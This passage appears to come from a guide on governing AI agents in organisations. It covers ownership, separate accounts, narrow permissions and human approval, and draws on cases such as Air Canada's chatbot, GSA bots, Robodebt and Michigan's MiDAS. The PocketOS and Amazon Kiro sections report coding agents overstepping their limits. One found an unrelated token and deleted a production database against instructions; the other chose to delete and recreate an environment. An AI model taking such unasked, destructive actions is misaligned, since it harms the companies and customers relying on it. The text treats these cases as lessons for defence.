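Poor records make the disagreement hard to settle. Chin said the contractors had met their targets, which had changed since the contracts were written, as happens in research. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, agreed that the targets had changed but said the records were too incomplete to establish whether anyone had met the revised ones. Signing a note each time the targets changed would have taken little effort and made it possible to check.

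### When the software speaks for the company

People inside an organisation can argue for years about who was responsible for a system, but a customer who has lost money needs only to know whether the organisation must pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it should not have to pay for what its chatbot had told a customer.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the reduction within the time limit, and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot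 had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the decision, the airline did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's description of the argument, not a quotation from Air Canada.

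Rivers answered that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. If 1,000 customers had relied on the same answer and suffered the same loss, damages would have been about C$650,000.

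To hold Air Canada liable, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Because Moffatt had to prove negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a defence. Rivers did not say what reasonable care would involve, but someone whose job was to compare the chatbot's answers with the airline's policies could have found the contradiction between them.

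The decision is weak authority for anything broader. Steve Hedley, a law professor, wrote to colleagues that it was low-level and dealt with the problem rather superficially (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never produced and not telling the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that followed programmed instructions. That continuity makes the result more likely to last, despite the thin reasoning. Still, the chatbot only gave information, and an agent that cancels a booking or signs an order would raise questions the tribunal did not have to answer.

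The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places some duties directly on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing loan applicants, so an agent that only pays invoices would normally fall outside them. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and lending. A deployer should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

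### Writing down who decides what

The agent's owner should usually be the person who runs the work it does. For an invoice agent, that would be the head of payments, who benefits when it works and deals with angry suppliers when it doesn't. A developer or vendor may understand the software better but has less reason to notice that a supplier has gone unpaid. The head of payments may need a technical deputy, and must be able to stop the agent without asking permission.

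Stopping the agent is only one of the decisions that somebody will have to make. The others are easier to assign before launch, when nobody is yet defending a mistake. A company might divide them like this:

| Decision | Example with an invoice agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | It has paid a supplier twice | The owner alone, or a named deputy if the owner is away |
| Widen its permissions | Letting it change suppliers' bank details | The owner asks, and the head of security must agree |
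| Accept a known risk | It misreads some handwritten invoices | The owner up to a fixed possible loss, and the finance director above that |
| Approve launch | Moving from test invoices to real payments | The finance director, after seeing the test results |
| Pay for repair | Recovering wrong payments and adding a check | The owner's budget up to a fixed sum, and the finance director's above that |

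Organisations already record who may sign contracts. The University of Texas System's *MDACC Delegation Chart* (2026) does this for MD Anderson. For banking services, it names the vice president who may sign and the president who delegated that power, gives the date of the delegation, and limits the power to certain banks. It also gives a general threshold of $5 million, above which most contracts need the board's approval. A similar page for an agent would let a new employee find out in a minute who can give the agent access to another system.

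Spending limits alone are easy to get around, as the fees just below the board's threshold at MD Anderson suggest. An agent's permissions can escape review in a similar way without anyone intending it. If a manager lets the agent read one more mailbox in March, update supplier addresses in May and issue small refunds in July, each change may look too minor to need a second opinion, but by August the agent can do far more than anyone approved at launch. The person who approves a change should therefore see the agent's full list of permissions and judge them as a whole.

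The company also needs to plan how long the owner stays in the job. After the ECSS failure, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed an amendment to match programme managers' terms to the main decision points in a project. For an agent, the person who requests approval to launch could stay until the company has reviewed the first few months of live results. The owner would then have to deal with the consequences of any optimistic promises. A company cannot stop an owner from resigning, and it would be foolish to keep a poor one just for continuity. If the owner leaves early, the successor should sign for the agent's current permissions, its known faults and anything the vendor has promised but not delivered. The finance director can act as owner until somebody signs.

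The contract with the vendor needs similar care, because *Moffatt* settled only what the airline owed its customer. Whether a company can recover such losses from its software vendor will depend largely on their contract. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or its instructions, report faults that other customers have found, and hand over logs after an incident. It should also state who pays to investigate and repair the damage. Without these terms, the owner may have to answer for a change that nobody at the company knew about. A small customer may not get all of them from a large vendor, in which case it can give the agent less access.

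Both sides should also sign any change to what the vendor has promised to deliver. MD Anderson's project began with one disease and grew to cover several. McRaven concluded that the hospital needed better records to justify payments on projects that change over time. Agent projects are likely to change too, since a company often learns what an agent is good for only after trying it.

### One owner or a committee

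At MD Anderson, a committee with real authority could have included the person planning the new records system, and would have made it harder for a project leader to declare the IT rules irrelevant. A committee can also keep working after any member leaves, which would have helped the Air Force.

But committees can miss things that each member assumes someone else has checked. In October 2015, an equipment committee at MD Anderson Cancer Center approved ChemLine, a project to automate a laboratory. The hospital's procedure also required approval of the IT funding. Its auditors later found evidence that the laboratory had consulted the IT department, but no evidence that anyone had approved the funding. A new IT director discovered the missing approval in March 2016. A project owner with a list of the required approvals could have found the problem before the committee met.

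Committees are also slow in an emergency. If an agent starts paying invoices twice on a Friday evening, an owner can disable its login within minutes, while a committee has to find enough members who are available and willing to decide. Members may hesitate to stop a system that a colleague has championed. Putting senior people formally in charge does not solve this, as Birmingham's experience illustrates.

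It is better to have one owner who can stop the agent alone but needs someone else's agreement to expand its permissions. An unnecessary stop usually causes some delay and manual work, while an unnecessary permission can let an agent send money that the company never gets back. For work like payroll, a stop also hurts people, so the owner needs a manual method ready before stopping the agent. A committee can still review the owner's decisions every few months and bring in expertise that the owner lacks.

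An owner whose career depends on the project may be the last person to admit it is failing, so someone outside the project, such as the head of security, should also be able to stop the agent. Responsibility can still be clear, because the owner answers for the results and for any request to restart the agent.

### Signs that nobody is in charge

Risks that nobody is responsible for are often easy to find in a company's own records. A risk list might include "agent may misread credit notes" with a severity score and a date, but no name. The company has then recorded the problem without making anyone responsible for fixing it. The disagreement over security plans for the General Services Administration's bots left a similar gap. Each serious risk needs the name of a person who can either pay to reduce it or formally accept it.

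Adoption targets can also separate authority from responsibility. Suppose a chief executive announces that agents will handle 80% of invoices by December, while the head of payments answers for any mistakes. If the head of payments restricts the agent after an error, the company may miss the target, and the chief executive will see only that. Whoever sets such a target should have to accept responsibility in writing for the extra risk it brings, or let the system's owner miss it for safety reasons without penalty.

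Disputes after a failure are a later, often expensive sign that a system had no clear owner. At MD Anderson, IBM said the hospital could have gone ahead with the system, while the hospital said it was going back to the market to see how far the industry had progressed. Within the hospital, the project leader cited the IT managers' silence. The dispute over Amazon's coding agent Kiro was similarly about whether to blame the agent or the access an engineer had given it. Before launch, a company can check for such disagreement by separately asking the vendor, the IT department and the team using the agent who would switch it off if it began making wrong payments that night. If they give different names, or each names one of the others, the agent does not yet have an owner.

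## Giving the system its own identity and narrow permissions

An owner who can switch an agent off still needs to know what it can access and which entries in the company's logs record its actions. Both are hard to determine if the agent uses an employee's login. Giving the agent a separate account helps little if that account can access everything.

Federal auditors, the founder of a small software company and Amazon have each described a program with more access than its task needed. The federal agency kept its bots, and the published accounts of the other two cases do not mention anyone abandoning a coding agent.

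### Bots at the General Services Administration

By December 2022 the General Services Administration (GSA) had retired 24 bots and had 119 active. The GSA Office of Inspector General, which also questioned the programme's savings, audited its security between October 2022 and March 2024. It found that the agency had written three rules for monitoring its bots and followed none of them.

GSA's policy required baseline monitoring, which would alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to. The programme never built it. The policy also required each bot's custodian, the employee who runs it, to review its activity log every week, but the custodians had no access to the logs. The programme also did not review every bot once a year before approving it for further use, as it was supposed to.

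In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA published a revised policy without any of these requirements. Programme managers told the auditors that many of the old security rules were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. They had a point, because a weekly log review is useless if the custodians assigned to it can't open the log. But GSA could have given them access instead of dropping the review. The auditors objected that GSA dropped rules as they found breaches of them, without first assessing which rules the programme needed.

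The staff who ran the connected systems often had no proper record of the bots either. The auditors picked 20 active bots, which signed in to 16 systems, and read the security plan for each system. None of the 16 plans described the bots' access as the policy required. Seven didn't mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorise the non-human accounts that GSA used to run them. The auditors chose the bots by judgement, so they did not project the result to all 21 systems that bots used, but at least three-quarters of those systems had deficient plans. When GSA learned of the problem, it changed the requirement to "suggested actions", then promised in its reply to the audit to restore the requirement.

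The auditors checked all 24 retired bots. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to these bots and failed to remove access for 55 of them within 14 days. Two kept access for more than four months to a bot that had handled social security numbers, and seven kept access to a similar bot for almost ten months. Eight still had access when the auditors asked. The programme's director said that GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers, and explained that nobody had considered how to retire bots when setting up the programme.

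GSA disputed part of this, saying the policy required only that someone notify account managers within 14 days. The auditors' description of the rule supports that reading, so the figure of 55 may overstate the number of breaches, but delays of four and ten months are hard to defend either way. GSA also said it disabled retired bots promptly, which would reduce the danger, though custodians and developers also had access to the underlying systems. The auditors described data at risk but did not report that anyone had misused it.

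GSA also objected to the warning that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. It called this "technically impossible", because its controls did not let a bot delete or overwrite data unless someone had programmed it to. The auditors replied that the warning was background from a guide by the government's RPA community, not a finding about GSA. GSA's defence is reasonable for scripted bots, but it would not work for an agent, which might use any function its login allows.

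GSA accepted all the recommendations. The inspector general's 2026 check on corrective action covered the earlier audit of savings, so it does not show whether the agency has made the security changes.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, wrote before he knew whether he would get the data back.

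The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

The agent needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also be used to delete production data. The agent sent a single command through Railway's API, which programs use to give the provider instructions. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

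The backups that Crane knew about were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main events. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted the volume immediately. In Railway's web dashboard, users had 48 hours to undo the same action.

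According to the reply, Crane was also wrong about the outcome. Railway recovered all the data. It keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But Crane had no way of knowing that, and an offsite copy doesn't help a rental desk on a Saturday morning if the customer can't find or restore it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, by his account, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

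The two accounts also seem to conflict over tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer could restrict to one environment such as staging. An exchange on Railway's support forum helps to reconcile them. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether Railway offered read-only access and was told that tokens should inherit the user's own permissions. Customers could apparently choose where an ordinary token worked but had much less control over what it could do there.

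Crane was therefore wrong that tokens had no limits, but right that they lacked the limit he needed. His web domains presumably belonged to the live service, so a token restricted to production could have managed them and still deleted the production volume. Railway accepted some responsibility too, because its token-creation page had not made it obvious which kind to pick.

Another customer had already lost data to the same command. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong production volume while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee answered that the API skipped the 48-hour window and the deletion was permanent. antjanlaban does not mention an agent, and a person could easily make the same mistake. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API now had the 48-hour window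 as well.

Crane emphasized what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken an instruction against destructive commands. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what led to the mistake. But the instruction did exist, and it did not stop the deletion. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits belong in the token and the API. Limiting the token to editing domains would have stopped the deletion without hindering the staging task, which never needed the token.

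### Whose permissions Kiro had

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* compares the newspaper's account with Amazon's. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. The newspaper reported that in both cases the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

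Amazon rejected this account. It said the interruption was caused by "misconfigured access controls" and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if Amazon had an internal failure that it does not count as an outage. Outsiders can't check because Amazon's post-mortem is internal.

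Amazon and the Financial Times disagree much more about who was to blame than about how the incident happened. Amazon says the engineer's role was too broad, and the Financial Times says Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions. If both are right, Kiro received the excess access that the engineer had been given by mistake. A separate account for Kiro with narrower permissions would have prevented this, even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

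Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would first have had to decide that deleting it was a sensible repair. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for comparison.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company had not explained who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Review may catch a bad change before it happens, but it doesn't limit what the agent could do if a reviewer misses one.

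A later dispute concerned outages at Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference to AI was gone before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved an AI tool. It said an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page, and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Nobody has said that an agent acted on its own in these incidents, so they reveal little about agents' permissions. But the dispute shows that Amazon's public sorting of incidents into "AI" and "not AI" is a poor guide to what went wrong.

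### Acting as a user or under its own account

Companies often let an agent use an employee's login because it is quick. The employee already has access, so nobody has to ask the IT department for a new account.

| Question | The agent uses an employee's login | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | Everything the employee can, including systems unrelated to the task | Whatever the company has granted that account |
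| Whose name is in the log? | The employee's, for both the person's actions and the agent's | The agent's |
| How does the owner cut off its access? | By changing or blocking the employee's login, which may lock the employee out too | By disabling the agent's account |
| What if the employee changes jobs? | The agent may lose access it needs or gain access it should not have | Its access stays the same until the owner changes it |

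A weakness of a separate account is that it can give users access to data their own logins would block. Suppose a company's agent can read both invoices and salaries because several departments use it. A clerk who is allowed to see only invoices could ask the agent for a colleague's salary, and the agent's account would permit the request.

The remedy is to allow only what both the agent and the person it is working for are permitted to do. If the agent may read invoices and salaries, and the clerk may read invoices and delivery records, the agent can read only invoices while working for that clerk. It still signs in under its own name, and the log also records who asked. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access without sharing a password, can support this. Railway offers OAuth for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

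Much of the guidance on identity predates agents. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes general security controls that cover account management, least privilege and credentials. GSA's 2020 bot policy applied them to software that signs in to other systems. Staff had to record whether a bot used its own credentials, its custodian's or those of a "named Robot User", how the bot's privileges differed from the custodian's, and under what conditions the credentials changed. An agent's owner could use the same questions, though GSA's experience suggests that someone also has to check that they have been answered.

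Newer proposals deal with agents directly. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, review several of them:

- The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting models to tools, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and gave to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By their account it specifies how a model calls a tool, but not who has the authority to carry out the action.
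- The Open Agent Passport checks each call against a written policy before it runs and keeps a signed record of the decision.
- SAGA has users register their agents with a central provider, and uses cryptography to control which agents may deal with one another.
- Progent gives developers a language for writing rules about which tools an agent may call and under what conditions.

These approaches address different parts of the problem, and a company's finance software may not support any of them. Ordinary accounts and expiring tokens will meet most of an invoice agent's needs.

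### Setting up the access

The agent's owner first lists each system the agent must use for its task and each action it must take there, then asks for an account that permits only those actions. Every agent needs a separate account. If three agents share one, nobody can tell from the log which one took an action, and the owner can't disable one agent without stopping all three.

The agent's credentials should expire soon after the task is due to finish, and work only for the listed actions in the listed environment. An agent that tests changes in staging, for example, should get a credential that does not work in production. Abdelwahab describes a newer way to connect agents to Railway that provides some of these limits. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that it does not have to keep on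 disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so he overstates the protection when he says that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Expiry also limits the damage a thief can do with a stolen token. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway's own systems and decrypted some of the variables that customers had stored there, where companies often keep passwords and tokens. The breach affected up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the first break-in at 07:28 on 20 October and its discovery at 13:58, six and a half hours later. An attacker could still do harm with a one-hour token before it expires, and may be able to steal its replacement if still inside the system. But a token without an expiry date stays useful until somebody cancels it.

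A new account is not enough if the agent can still read old credentials. The PocketOS agent found a token in a readable file and used it though nobody had given it the token, so a restricted account of its own would have made no difference. The agent should run in a separate workspace that contains only its own credentials. Before launch, someone should search that workspace for stray keys and passwords, cancel any they find, and check that the agent can't open the files of the person who started it.

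Deletion rights should belong to a separate account that a named person uses and the agent can't. If the task involves removing records, the agent can mark them for deletion and the system can erase them after a delay. The system should also keep earlier versions of records, because an agent that can edit every field of a supplier's record can blank them all, effectively deleting it.

At least one backup should be kept under a separate account, preferably with a different provider, and the agent should never have access to that account's credentials. The owner also needs to know how to restore data from it. PocketOS had a usable copy all along but could not access it.

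Finally, the person responsible for each connected system should record the agent's access before issuing the credential. GSA's incomplete security plans show what happens when nobody has to do this. If the record is a condition of getting the credential, the agent's team has a reason to see that it exists. An entry can be short:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Account | invoice-agent-01 |
| Owner | Head of payments |
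| May do | Read this month's invoices and create draft payments |
| May not do | Release payments, edit suppliers or delete anything |
| Credential lasts | One hour, renewed only while the agent is working |
| Who reads the log | Deputy head of payments, every week |
| Access ends | 30 June, unless the owner asks again |

The system's owner can then compare these entries with the existing accounts and disable any account without an entry. The person who reads the log must have permission to open it, which GSA overlooked. Permissions also have to change when people's jobs change. Sohail and Haider found that early versions of their software missed role changes during a session because they worked out a user's permissions only once, at the start.

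### One broad token and three narrow ones

An invented company with 40,000 past invoices and 1,200 suppliers illustrates the benefit. Its invoice agent reads new invoices, prepares payments for a manager to release, and tries out changes in a test copy of the finance system. The agent could do all three jobs with one administrator's token or with a separate, narrow token for each.

| What the company could lose | With the broad token | With all three narrow tokens |
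|---|---|---|
| Past invoices | The agent can delete all 40,000 | It can't change or delete any |
| Supplier records | It can delete them or alter bank details | It can't open them |
| Payments | It can release or cancel any payment | It can add up to 100 drafts a day, which a manager must release |
| Test copy | It can delete it | It can delete it |
| Backups | It can delete them | It can't reach them |

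In the worst case, the agent misuses all three narrow tokens on the same day. The company loses its test copy, which staff can rebuild, and a manager spends five hours rejecting the 100 bad drafts in the queue, at three minutes each. An agent misusing the broad token could destroy the company's financial history and the backups needed to restore it. It could also send real money to the wrong accounts.

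Narrow tokens do less to prevent leaks. An agent has to read invoices to process them, and it might copy anything it reads into an email to the wrong supplier. In the Sinch survey, data leaks were the most common reason for withdrawing an agent. The company should therefore restrict reading as tightly as deletion. If the agent receives 800 invoices a month and can open only the current month's, a leak exposes at most 800 documents instead of 40,000.

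Splitting the tokens means that someone has to create and renew each one, and that the agent will sometimes stop halfway through a job because it lacks a permission nobody foresaw. An employee may then paste in an administrator's token to finish the work. To prevent this, the owner needs a quick way to grant missing permissions.

### Whether better models make this unnecessary

One could argue that this effort compensates for the weaknesses of models that will soon be obsolete. A sufficiently capable agent would notice that a volume held production data and leave it alone, so the company could give the agent the same access as a trusted employee.

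Better models make some mistakes less often. But Crane was using what he called the flagship model, partly to rule out a weaker model as the cause, and a similar accident has happened with a newer one. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another apparent case, in which an agent had access to a production server. These reports don't show how often such accidents happen, because people don't report the runs in which nothing goes wrong.

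Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one action in a million is a mistaken attempt to delete something important. The company should expect an attempt about every 100 days. With a model that is ten times more reliable, it should expect one about every 1,000 days, but it may then give its agents ten times as much work, which brings the interval back to 100 days. If the agents have no deletion rights, the attempts fail however often they occur.

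A more skilled agent can also make broad access more dangerous. A weak agent might have stopped at the PocketOS credential mismatch, but the one Crane used searched other files, found a token and worked out the right command. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a July test in which models took unauthorised actions against outsiders. It argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A better model also doesn't help when someone steals its credentials, which the attack on Railway could have allowed.

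The objection to narrow permissions is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. In a test copy that staff can rebuild in an hour, with no customer data and no route to production, broad access may save more time than staff spend on repairs. A good record there may also justify giving the agent another job, with the permissions for that job, but not access to the backups, which it doesn't need to process invoices.

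### What permissions could not prevent in the "Bounded Autonomy" trials

Sohail and Haider tested how much such limits achieve, using software they built that sits between a language model and a business application for managing clients. The software gives the model a fixed list of actions, leaving out those the current user may not perform. If a permission check fails with an error, it withholds the action. It also checks that requests are complete, asks which record the user means if several match, and holds some actions until the user confirms them. The application then carries out the action under its usual rules.

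With these safeguards on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. It completed 17 of the same 25 with the permission filter, the check on details and the confirmation step turned off, and twice changed the wrong client's records. Routine actions took about 6 seconds with the safeguards and 4.5 without. The comparison figure of 81 seconds for a person comes from industry benchmarks, as nobody did the tasks by hand.

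The agent with fewer restrictions finished less work, partly because it did not receive the explanations that came with the safeguards' refusals. When a user asked for a new client record without giving an email address or phone number, the full system reported which details were missing, and the model asked for them. Without the check, the model got only a general error message and guessed at values until its third attempt succeeded. An agent that receives only "access denied" may similarly waste effort on workarounds, so a refusal should include what is missing and whom to ask.

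In three tasks, a user asked for an action their permissions didn't allow. The filter, when on, hid the forbidden action from the model. When it was off, the model requested the action and the application's own server refused all three times. The server also blocked every attempt to reach another workspace's data, with or without the filter. For these tasks, the application was already safe enough without the filter, which mostly made the refusal clearer.

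The trials were small. Sohail and Haider tested their own product on one application, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that was already old, and ran each task once in each condition. A system that did something unsafe in one trial in ten would get through 25 trials without a fault about 7% of the time. They argue that repetition would add nothing where code enforces a permission, because the code gives the same answer every time. That holds if the permission is right, but a misconfigured role, like the one Amazon described, enforces the wrong rule just as consistently.

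Both unsafe actions were within the user's permissions. In one, the user asked the system to update John's phone number, but three clients were called John. With the safeguards off, the model picked one, changed the wrong record and reported success. In the other, it added a note to the wrong client's record. Narrower access would not have prevented either mistake, because the user had asked the system to change client records.

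## Choosing what the system may do alone and what a person must approve

Having a person approve each action first can guard against mistakes like the change to the wrong John's phone number, but each approval takes some of the time the system is meant to save.

Two governments removed most human checks from benefits systems and later had to reverse at least tens of thousands of decisions. Both systems applied fixed rules to income records and did not use a language model, so they are better evidence of what happens when nobody checks decisions than of the mistakes an agent would make.

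### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while employers reported it to the tax office for longer periods, often the whole year. An automated system compared the two and asked people to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not disprove the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the average as what they had really earned in each one.

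Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$15,600 for the year, which the system averages to A$600 for each of the 26 fortnights. Under simplified rules, she may earn A$150 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$225 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,925 in total. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$3,217.50.

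Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people without standard full-time jobs were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

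*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the Commission's overview. Before Robodebt, according to the overview, a discrepancy was only a reason to look at a file. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person, and if necessary required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department aimed to remove its staff from the process almost entirely. The people it accused had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for wages five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department's letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would reply online.

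Failing to reply counted against people, but in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, and some letters went to addresses people had left years before. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Replying did not always help, because some people confirmed their yearly income without any warning that the system would average it.

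The department could not have kept its officers' checks at the new scale. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the officers would have needed about 43 years, so the expected savings depended on skipping their checks.

But an approval step alone would not have saved Robodebt, because its legal basis was unsound. The law tied benefits to what people actually earned each fortnight, and in 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging income might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. An official who checked the arithmetic and signed every letter would have issued the same unlawful debts. Officers under the old system had prevented errors by getting better pay records, which an approval step alone would not have required.

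The Robodebt Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or revised it drastically in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent, but ministers defended it. The government began rolling back the live system in November 2019, when it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

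Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

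The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it wanted a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. These measures would let outsiders catch errors that the department had missed or preferred to ignore.

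### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could determine that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty without staff reviewing the case. The software recorded fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the federal appeals case *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023).

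MiDAS also averaged a claimant's earnings over every week of a quarter, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Someone who earned $2,600 in the first four weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $200 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which they truthfully reported no work.

The best-known error rate comes from an early review of 22,427 automatic findings. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final review was larger and allows a comparison. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

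| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have helped, but the agency did not assign them cases at random, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. Even 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests that the rate was high because staff had often relied on the same misleading number as the computer, wages averaged over a quarter. Partway through the review of cases that staff had handled, that averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals.

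The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended fraud. The lack of review was only one cause of the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports a major fault in importing data that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

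Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and has since let only trained staff make them. It made that commitment part of a federal court agreement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency did not abandon the software, but it stopped letting the software decide who had committed fraud. It could have discovered the problem much earlier, because 85% of the automatic findings were wrong and a supervisor who properly rechecked ten of them would have expected to find eight or nine errors.

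### Gartner's four levels

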